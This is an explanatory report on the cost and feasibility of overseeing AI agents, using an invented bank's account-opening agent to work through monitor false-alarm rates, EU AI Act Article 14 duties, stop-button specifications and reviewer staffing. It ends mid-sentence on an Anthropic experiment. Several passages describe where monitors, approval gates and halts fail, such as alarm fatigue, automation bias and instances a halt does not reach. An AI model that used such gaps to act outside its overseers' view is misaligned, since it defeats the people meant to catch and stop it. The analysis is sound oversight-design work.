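# Technical Feasibility and Implementation Effort in the Oversight of Autonomous AI Systems

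## What oversight mechanisms are, and the difference between possible and built

An oversight mechanism is a part of a system, technical or staffed, that lets people (or tools acting for them) see, limit, stop or reverse what the system does. Examples include the emergency stop on a factory robot and a bank's rule that a second clerk must sign large transfers. AI systems need mechanisms of their own because many now work as agents, which use tools to pursue a task with little or no human input between steps. An agent may look up a customer, run a program, send an email and make a payment before anyone looks at what it has done. Each of these actions is a tool call.

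Laws and company safety plans call for oversight of autonomous AI systems, and the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. But people who propose human oversight typically do not specify what it should involve (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Calling a mechanism "feasible" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a laboratory has made it work once or that it runs today on every copy of the system. Getting from the first stage to the second takes a great deal of work.

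### Watching and acting

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on the management literature to distinguish oversight from control. They use a 1981 definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight, in a definition from 2000, means watching over what others do without doing it oneself. Someone in control therefore acts directly, while an overseer watches and can intervene.

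Manheim and Homewood conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires a control. An alarm is of little use to an engineer who cannot halt the machine. They also concede that the boundary between oversight and control depends partly on how the system is described. If a human inspector checks the output of an automated production line, a manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside or as part of a larger system that controls its own output, without changing anything in the factory. For costing purposes, it is simplest to count both alarms and controls as oversight mechanisms, and then ask how fast each has to work. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Banks can leave some fraud checks until after a transaction because they can still reverse it.

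### A bank's agent and six mechanisms

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to open accounts. The agent reads applicants' documents, queries identity databases, fills in forms, writes to customers and activates accounts. It makes 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, such as accepting a forged passport or sending one customer's documents to another. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The company that developed the AI system is the provider, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

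Six kinds of mechanism are open to the bank:

- Human approval makes the agent wait before certain tool calls until a person says yes.
- An automated monitor reads what the agent does, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or blocks what looks harmful.
- Limits on action put some things out of the agent's reach, for instance by giving it no password for the payments system.
- Records preserve enough detail about each call for someone to reconstruct later what happened.
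- A stopping mechanism halts the agent, if necessary in the middle of a task.
- An undoing mechanism reverses what the agent has already done, such as opening an account for the wrong person.

Deployers usually combine several oversight mechanisms. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a layered arrangement of narrow permissions, spending caps, trial runs and content filters, with human approval for irreversible actions. It adds that approval raises cost and slows the system's responses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It divides the work between developers, who build the interfaces and the means for an agent to pause and request input, and deployers, who choose which forms of oversight suit their operation.

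The choice depends heavily on whether the bank can reverse an action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when the action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such agents need confirmation prompts, limits that the deployer can adjust, and the ability to undo actions "where technically feasible". That qualification could excuse very little or nearly everything, depending on how it is interpreted.

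### Feasibility, effort and the cost of a lifetime

Technical feasibility is whether a mechanism can work at all with known methods, regardless of the effort required. Implementation effort is the labour, money, delay and lost performance involved in building, proving, running and maintaining it. Safety law has long made a similar distinction. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes a 1949 judgment that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner of a workplace had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble".

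Some oversight mechanisms are not technically feasible. A bank, for example, cannot unsend an email that a stranger has already read, however much it spends. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents. It adds that even effective oversight can impose significant costs and limit an agent's autonomy, which is the main reason for using one.

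*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ways in which states might check on each other's AI projects. A "High" rating means that the paper identifies no major technological hurdle. The paper acknowledges that many of the mechanisms would take substantial effort from thousands of people. It assumes that this part would be easy given enough political will, and it calls such assumptions very optimistic. Quoting a rating without these assumptions leaves out the effort involved, and a "High" rating does not mean that a mechanism could be ready by next year.

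For a mechanism that has to run in a real business, the effort breaks down like this:

lifetime cost = build + proof + (running cost per action × actions) + (rework per change × changes)

Build covers designing and programming the mechanism and connecting it to everything it has to watch or restrain. Proof covers the testing and documentation that give someone outside the project a reason to believe it works. The running cost covers computing, staff time, delay and the value of harmless work that the mechanism blocks. Rework covers checking the mechanism again, and often adjusting it, each time the model, a tool or the bank's business changes. The formula ignores the fact that a bank hires whole people and that some changes are much worse than others, and it leaves out the cost of harm that the mechanism fails to prevent.

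A monitor for the bank shows how these costs add up, again with invented prices. Building it costs $150,000 and proving it $100,000. Computing costs a fifth of a cent per call, or $200 a day. The bank changes something relevant once a month, and each change takes $20,000 of rework. The total over three years is about $1.19 million, and at these prices the build is roughly an eighth of it. The bank pays for building and proving once, but computing and rework costs grow with traffic and with time, so a plan that covers only the build becomes less accurate the more the bank uses its agent. Such a plan can also favour the wrong mechanism. For example, a confirmation button costs little to program but needs somebody to press it all day.

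Older kinds of system give some support for taking the later terms seriously. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, and have typically reported that about 80 percent goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. This is a yearly share across many systems, some of them very old, so it does not show how the lifetime cost of a single new system divides. Estimates of running costs can also be wrong. GAO's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth* (2026) covers 36 reviews of American weapon systems, in which the Defense Department found critical growth in operating and support costs for 14. One of the tests for "critical" is a rise of at least 25 percent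 over the latest independent estimate for the rest of the system's life. Weapon systems are very different from account-opening software, and neither figure should go into the bank's budget.

### Four stages between an idea and a working safeguard

Engineers in other fields grade the maturity of a technology before they rely on it. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adapted such a scale from spacecraft development, running from research through product development to deployment. A coarser scale is enough for oversight mechanisms, provided that it has a place for upkeep:

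1. Demonstrated in research: someone has shown in an experiment that the mechanism works on some set of tasks.
2. Built in one product: a team has made it work inside a real system, with that system's data and users.
3. Deployed wherever the system runs: its coverage, the share of the system's activity that it actually reaches, is complete or close to it.
4. Maintained through changes: it still works after new models, new tools and new uses.

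A monitor can read an agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. So it is fair to call monitoring an agent's reasoning feasible at the first stage. The bank still has to find out whether its provider will share the reasoning text. If so, someone must connect the monitor to the account-opening software and to the overnight batch job that another department set up without telling anyone. The monitor may also need changes when the provider releases a new model that writes its reasoning differently. The paper's result does not help with these tasks, which it was not meant to address.

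The fourth stage can fail even if no one changes the mechanism. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a person on board can take the wheel if rain blocks the sensors. The plan no longer works if the same car is used to carry children. That change is abrupt. It is harder to notice drift, a gradual change in a system, its inputs or its users that makes an earlier test or setting invalid.

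Mechanisms also don't always pass through the stages in order. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on agents that write software, describes a study that compared academic papers with deployed products. The mechanisms that companies deploy (policies set in advance, approval at run time, restricted permissions) barely appeared in the papers. A mechanism can therefore be widely used with little evidence that it works.

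### Why most alarms are false

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly blocks or flags. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Of the bank's 100,000 daily calls, 99,990 are harmless and 10 are harmful. If the bank's monitor has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent, each day it will catch 9 of the 10 harmful calls and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be for a harmful call.

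Nothing is broken here. Harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so a small error rate on the big group swamps a high success rate on the tiny one. Statisticians call the underlying frequency of the thing one is looking for (here 1 in 10,000) the base rate, and the habit of ignoring it the base-rate fallacy. The habit is common enough that *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) set out to measure it among students of machine learning. One known remedy is to count whole cases instead of juggling percentages. With the miss rate held at 10 percent, the bank's count looks like this:

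| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

A perfect miss rate would hardly help. It would turn 9 real alarms into 10, still against 1,000 false ones in the top row.

Computer security faced this problem a generation ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but he interpreted studies of power stations and paper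 mills as showing that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000 (the top two rows of the table).

A claim about how often a monitor's alarms are right therefore means little without the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of bad cases and at least 70 percent of its flags are right, assuming that 8 percent of cases are bad. (The 8 percent is the rate of malicious requests from users, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a stand-in for misbehaviour by models.) A monitor that only just meets both thresholds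 wrongly flags about 2.8 percent of harmless cases. In the bank, the same monitor would raise some 2,800 false alarms a day alongside 7 or 8 real ones, so the share of its flags that are right would fall from 70 percent to under 0.3 percent.

A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the chance that the monitor goes off at any step of a safe sequence. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40 percent of harmless tasks that take 50 calls each. The bank's rates are all per tool call.

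False alarms also raise the bank's costs. The $200 a day for the monitor covers computing but not the staff who read the alarms. At three minutes each, a thousand alarms take 50 hours of staff time a day, which at $40 an hour costs $2,000, ten times the computing bill. Over three years, this staff time brings the total cost to about $3.4 million, of which the build is less than 5 percent. The bank can save some of those hours by raising the monitor's threshold for flagging a call, but the monitor will then miss more of the ten harmful calls.

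## Turning a duty of oversight into an engineering specification

The bank's engineers cannot build "oversight" until someone tells them what it has to do. For a bank in the EU, the first place to look is Article 14 of the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Opening accounts may not be enough to make the bank's agent high-risk, so suppose that the agent also scores applicants for an overdraft. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU AI Act: Guidance On Classifying High-risk AI Systems*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act: Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, so adding a clerk to the process would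 not take the agent out of the high-risk class.

### What Article 14 requires

The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, and to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
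- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These are human abilities, so they are awkward to specify. A provider can show that its product has a stop button, but whether the clerk on duty would press it in time depends on the clerk, their training and the time of day. The whole list is also qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple system needs less of it.

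The most definite duty in Article 14, and the only one that contains a number, covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An engineer can build the rule into software in a week, and a manager can work out the staffing cost.

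Article 14 divides the work between provider and deployer. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider builds some measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. A system may need one type or both. This gives the provider a good deal of freedom, because it can replace a mechanism it would rather not build with a paragraph in the deployer's instructions.

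### What "technically feasible" leaves out

Article 14 sets no cost limit on "technically feasible", so a measure that doubles a product's price can still qualify. It also does not specify who decides what is feasible, how well a measure must work, or whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or a supplier must already sell the method. A provider could argue that monitoring for forged passports is feasible because such monitors exist, or infeasible because none catches every forgery.

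Cost can still matter because of the words "commensurate" and "proportionate". Neither refers to money, but a regulator judging whether a measure is in proportion to a risk will find it hard to ignore what the measure costs.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. "In as far as" concerns how much a risk can be reduced, whereas "when" in Article 14 concerns only whether a measure can be built into the product. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Together, the two articles favour removing dangers over relying on a person to watch for them. For example, nobody has to watch for improper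 payments by the bank's agent if it has no password for the payments system.

Other safety laws explicitly make cost a factor. Under the 1949 British judgment on what is "reasonably practicable", an employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the United States, a workplace limit on a toxic substance must be technologically feasible, meaning that a typical firm could meet it in most of its operations, and economically feasible, meaning that the cost would not threaten the industry's survival. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety regulator did not also have to weigh costs against benefits.

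These tests can lead to different results for the same measure. Suppose the bank considers keeping an officer on duty day and night to stop the agent if it goes wrong, and that this would prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year. At $40 an hour, the post would cost about $350,000 a year, so it would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits. The British test would probably require it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The post is obviously technically feasible, so it would also pass both American tests if banks in general could afford one.

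If the officer prevented only $10,000 of harm a year, the British test would probably excuse the bank from funding the post, although British law fixes no ratio of cost to harm prevented. The post would still be feasible in both the American and the European sense. "Technically feasible" therefore sets no limit on what the bank must spend. Any limit has to come from "commensurate" and "proportionate", and the Act gives no figures for either.

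### A regulator's attempt

Spain's AI regulator has tried to turn the duties into practical measures. Its non-binding guideline (AESIA, 2025) goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and illustrates its advice with an insulin pump and a system that awards social aid.

Its most testable proposal concerns automation bias. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately makes the system produce wrong outputs, but only in test environments. For example, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. This turns the duty to "remain aware" into a test that a person can pass or fail, though AESIA sets no pass mark.

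AESIA also divides the work more clearly than Article 14 does. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the technical means for that level. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action even when the volume is high, though it concedes in the same passage that volume often makes this impossible.

The staff time the bank needs for approvals depends heavily on what counts as an action. If opening an account takes 50 tool calls, the agent's 100,000 daily calls amount to 2,000 applications. At one minute per approval, staff would spend 1,667 hours a day approving every call, or 33 hours approving every application. The guideline does not specify whether the bank should count calls or applications.

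On interruption, AESIA calls for a mechanism that allows "immediate deactivation", a business continuity plan to restore the process afterwards, and manuals that explain how to stop the system, but it gives no times. Immediate deactivation can also conflict with Article 14's "safe state", because an insulin pump that stops at once may leave a patient without insulin. The bank's engineers would still have to write most of the specification.

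### "Able to interrupt", as requirements

A usable specification has to settle six points. The figures here are invented, like the bank:

| Point to settle | A requirement that the bank could test | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | An alert within 15 minutes of a fault that makes 5% of calls harmful | Computing, and staff time spent on false alarms |
| Time to decide | Someone with authority answers the alert within 5 minutes, day or night | Night and weekend staff |
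| Time to halt | No tool call runs more than 1 minute after the order | A gateway through which every call has to pass |
| State after the halt | No account is active without a finished identity check, and staff can resume or cancel each application | A way to pause and cancel at every step |
| Who may trigger it | Any clerk on duty can stop the agent, but only two named managers can restart it | Training, and stops pressed by mistake |
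| Reach | The halt covers every instance, including the overnight batch job | Finding all the instances and keeping the list current |

On these questions, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, and that a halt leave the system in a safe state. The bank and its provider decide the rest.

The times taken to detect a fault, decide what to do and halt the agent add up. Suppose a faulty update from the provider makes the agent misread one type of identity card, so that 5 percent of its calls become harmful. If the agent works evenly round the clock, it makes about 69 calls a minute, of which 3.5 are now harmful. With 15 minutes to detect the fault, 5 to decide and 1 to halt, about 73 harmful calls go through. Halving the time to halt would prevent fewer than 2 of them, while halving the time to detect would prevent 26. Spending money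 on a faster stop button therefore makes little sense until the bank has dealt with the other delays.

**Detection.** The bank's monitor has a false positive rate of 1 percent, so on a normal day it raises about 42 false alarms an hour. Halting at every alarm would stop the agent about a thousand times a day. The bank could instead send an alert when the monitor raises 80 alarms within any 60 minutes. The faulty update would trigger that alert after about 12 minutes. But if applications doubled on a Monday morning, false alarms alone would trigger it, so the rule should use the share of calls flagged instead of the number.

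Such a rule would also miss a fault that affects one call in a thousand, which adds only about 4 alarms an hour. The requirement in the table therefore specifies the size of the fault. A requirement to "detect malfunctions within 15 minutes" would be impossible to meet, because some malfunctions are too slight to show up in that time.

The round-the-clock duty officer, who costs $350,000 a year, can respond within five minutes. An engineer on call at home would be much cheaper, but if that engineer takes half an hour to respond, the number of harmful calls rises from 73 to about 160. With cover only during office hours, a fault that begins at ten in the evening and goes unanswered until eight the next morning lets through more than 2,000 harmful calls.

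The bank could also let software halt the agent without human approval. That would cut the harmful calls to about 56, whatever the time of day, but the software would occasionally stop the agent needlessly, delaying about 83 applications for each hour of downtime. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt the system, and its text does not prevent the bank from adding an automatic halt. People would then mostly decide when to restart the agent.

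If each application takes half an hour, about 42 are in progress when the bank halts the system. The bank can let them finish or freeze them where they are. Letting them finish leaves no application incomplete, but it allows roughly another 1,000 calls, of which about 52 would be harmful. Freezing them avoids those calls but leaves 42 applicants partly processed, some with a customer number but no account, others with an account but no identity check. At fifteen minutes each, sorting them out takes a little over ten hours of staff time, or about $420.

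Freezing looks like the better option here, but only if somebody has built a way to pause and cancel at each step. Otherwise, a halt could leave accounts open to people nobody has checked, which is hard to call a safe state.

Article 14 gives the power to stop the agent to the people the deployer chooses to oversee it. If only a senior manager may stop the agent, the five minutes can pass while a clerk looks for the manager. Giving more people that power makes stopping faster but leads to more mistakes. The bank can let many people stop the agent and only a few restart it, because a needless stop delays some applications, while a mistaken restart brings back the fault.

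Suppose the overnight batch job makes a tenth of all calls and the halt does not reach it. The fault then continues at 500 harmful calls a day and passes the original 73 in under four hours. A faster halt would not make up for that. The provider cannot fix the gap because it may not know that the batch job exists, so the requirement for reach has to fall largely on the deployer.

The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents whose joint actions serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, which hints at how far the halt should extend. That rule is about classification, and requiring one stop button to cover all the agents would be a further step. Still, a bank would have a weak case if it told a regulator that its batch job was a separate system.

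### The official forecast of effort

The Commission paid for an estimate of these costs before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked at the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They put human oversight at €7,764 a year for an average AI system, out of €29,277 for five requirements together. (The others were training data, record-keeping, information for users, and robustness and accuracy.)

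The cost estimate for oversight has three parts: €6,400 for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's year, €500 for additional software, and €864 for 27 hours of administration and training at €32 an hour. It does not include the cost of delays or of harmless work that an overseer blocks. Yet respondents to the Commission's consultation had warned that human oversight could do damage where speed matters, as in avoiding a road accident or in high-frequency trading.

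Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how many existing systems lacked sufficient oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether compliance would mean redesigning the system. The Act did not yet exist, so they worked from a 2020 Commission policy paper. They assumed that an average system costs €170,000, based on web pages that quote prices for custom AI. They kept an hourly rate of €32 as an EU average, although stakeholders told them it was too low. They also treated providers and deployers as one, so the forecast does not show who pays. After a discount for what companies already do, they expected the total of €29,277 to fall to €18,629 by 2025.

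By the study's own measure of working time, a tenth of a working year is 195 hours. The bank's staff would spend that long reading the monitor's alarms in just four days, and the round-the-clock duty post needs 45 times as many hours a year. The bank is an invented, busy example, so this mismatch does not refute an economy-wide average, but it does show a problem with the method, which scales costs with the price of the AI system. Two €170,000 agents get the same cost forecast even if one makes a hundred calls a day and the other a hundred thousand. When a mechanism's main expense is people reading, approving and responding, its cost depends far more on the number of actions than on the system's purchase price.

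A separate dispute concerns quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and updates its products. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. The Centre for Data Innovation, another think tank, wrote in 2021 that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed such a system. It also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025.

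CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the study's own team, answers the larger claim well. The critics appear to have applied the full compliance cost, 17 percent of a system's value, to all spending on AI, whereas the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the work.

CEPS was less convincing on the €400,000. It replied that the study estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that the critics had probably added the two upper figures together. But the study itself adds setup and maintenance, giving a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system, including the assessment of one product. The critics were quoting the top of that range. CEPS was right that only some companies would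 face this cost, since many already have a quality management system and can reuse it for later products. Most of these figures came from interviews with a single expert at Philips, though six of eleven workshop participants judged them the most realistic available.

A sensible oversight budget for the bank's provider would include part of the cost of the quality management system, but not all of it, because the system also covers everything else about the product. Of the €71,400 a year, €62,400 pays for one person to keep the procedures and technical documents up to date. That salary is eight times the study's whole allowance for human oversight. Some of that person's work would go into keeping the stop procedure correct after each update, so leaving the cost out entirely would be misleading.

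### Late standards and postponed duties

Companies usually get detailed requirements of this kind from technical standards. The AI Act gives them a strong reason to wait for a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, regulators presume that its system complies with the duties it covers.

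According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver harmonised standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

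The standard on human oversight has also changed. In December 2025, AESIA directed readers to a draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, Part 1 of the draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was titled only "Logging". Oversight had moved to a new Part 3, which ISS (2026), the Serbian standards institute, registered as a project in March, when it still covered transparency too. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, appeared in August under the title "Human oversight" and was open for public comment until 7 October. The standard on risk management, the subject of Article 9, was also a CEN draft in May.

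The new Part 3 may be less useful to the bank than to its provider. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the draft, describes it as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A single time to halt that suits both an insulin pump and a bank would be hard to set, so the standard could more easily require each provider to state and test its own.

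The EU postponed the duties because the standards were missing. Under a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

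TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready before the rules applied, and denied that the EU was backing down. The delay had other causes too. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification* reports that the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and that member states had trouble appointing enforcers.

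Besides the official explanation for the delay, TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules. Whatever the motive, the people whom the duties protect must wait longer for that protection. Someone wrongly refused an overdraft by an automated system in the spring of 2027, for example, cannot complain that the bank has broken Article 14, because the article will not yet apply. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, has also criticised the process of writing the standards, and in November 2026 it pressed for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

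The lack of final standards justifies delaying work on some duties more than on others. A provider that designs its test reports and technical files too early may have to redo them if the final standard prescribes another format. That risk is small for a stop mechanism, because the bank is unlikely to breach a future standard by halting its agent too quickly or by including the overnight batch job. It can start on both without waiting for CEN.

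## Human approval and its staffing cost

If the bank requires human approval before the agent activates an account, each activation goes through an approval gate with five steps:

1. The agent proposes the tool call.
2. The software pauses the agent and saves the state of the application.
3. A reviewer sees the proposed call, along with the documents and checks behind it.
4. The reviewer approves, changes or rejects it.
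5. The software checks that the decision still fits the facts, carries it out and lets the agent resume.

A programmer could build the pause and the buttons in a few days, though two details are easy to forget. If an applicant withdraws while the request is waiting, a late approval should not open the account. The bank also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers.

Companies that run driverless vehicles have had to deal with both problems. If no remote helper responds to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to a US senator. Motional's letter to the same senator describes a car that stops, sends a remote worker its proposed plan, and checks its surroundings again before acting on the answer. If no reviewer responds, the bank can leave the application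 on hold, much as the truck pulls over.

### Deciding what to ask and what to show

Somebody has to write the rule for which calls go to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself. The system may register high uncertainty and carry on unless its developers have built a way to hand over. One of the paper's examples is a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. The bank would have to program, test and update a list of such triggers.

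The rule that selects calls for human review limits how many harmful calls reviewers can stop. If it picks a tenth of the bank's calls at random, reviewers will see about one of the 10 harmful calls a day, and the other nine will go through however careful the reviewers are. A useful rule has to pick out suspicious calls, which makes it a kind of monitor with its own miss rate.

Reviewers also need enough context to disagree. They can't judge a request to "activate account 48213" without the passport image, the database results and the agent's messages to the customer. Putting these on one screen will probably take much longer than programming the approval buttons. The EDPS also recommends showing how confident the system is and why it reached its decision.

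Even with more information, reviewers can make poor decisions because of automation bias. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The bank could ask reviewers to record their own view of a passport before seeing the agent's, but each review would take longer.

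Time pressure makes careful review harder still. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The study consisted of four small workshops on how participants experienced oversight, so it does not show which approach catches more errors.

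### The staffing calculation

The number of reviewers a gate needs follows from three quantities:

reviewers on duty = reviews per hour × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer-hour

If 10 percent of the bank's calls go to a person and each review takes two minutes, the bank needs 10,000 reviews a day, or about 333 hours of work. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 417 reviews an hour, which take about 833 minutes.

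Reviewers take breaks, so they work less than 60 minutes in each hour. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. According to its letter to the senator, this leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a shift from 9:45 to 6:00, or about 50 minutes an hour. At that rate, the bank needs 17 reviewers on duty. At $40 an hour, they cost about $16,300 a day, or $6 million a year, which is some 80 times the computing bill for the bank's monitor.

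Even 17 reviewers are barely enough, because with breaks about 14 are at their screens at any moment, and the work needs 13.9. Requests also arrive in clumps, and a team with so little spare capacity takes a long time to clear a queue. The table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, and assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely around two minutes.

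| Reviewers at their screens | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99% | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 93% | 75 seconds |
| 16 | 87% | 28 seconds |
| 17 | 82% | 13 seconds |

An application takes 50 calls, so it needs human approval five times on average. With 14 reviewers at their screens, a half-hour application would take more than two hours. With 16, approval would add about 12 minutes, most of it spent on the reviews themselves. Keeping 16 reviewers at their screens requires 20 on duty, which costs about $7 million a year.

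The short waits depend on a shared queue. If each of the 16 reviewers had a separate queue, the average wait at the same workload would be about 13 minutes, because an idle reviewer could not help a busy colleague. A bank that splits its reviewers among branches or product teams will therefore need more reviewers to keep waits equally short.

A shared queue does not help much when everyone is busy. If requests double for an hour on a Monday morning, the 16 reviewers fall about 350 requests behind. Once requests return to their normal rate, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 63 an hour, so they need over five hours to catch up.

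Training adds to the staffing cost. Motional trains its remote staff for about 60 days. Bank reviewers may need much less, but staffing 20 posts around the clock takes about 90 full-time employees, and one week's training for all of them would cost $144,000 in wages, almost as much as building the monitor.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* also suggests people can cost more than computing. It puts human oversight at 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, frequently account for 20 to 25 percent. These shares exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total is lower. McKinsey advises companies on such projects and does not publish the data behind the estimate.

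McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when banks take on new customers. A run is a whole job rather than a single tool call, so the invented bank would review 200 to 400 applications a day. In one of McKinsey's examples, onboarding another 2,500 customers adds about $5,000 to annual costs, or $2 each. If the oversight shares apply there too, each review would cost $7 to $15, enough for 10 to 22 minutes at the bank's $40 an hour. This is a rough inference, since the figures may not be comparable. But even at 15 minutes per review, the bank's staff would spend 50 to 100 hours a day on reviews instead of 333.

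### What reviewers catch

All this spending assumes that reviewers recognise harmful calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, traditionally asks its user to approve commands one at a time.

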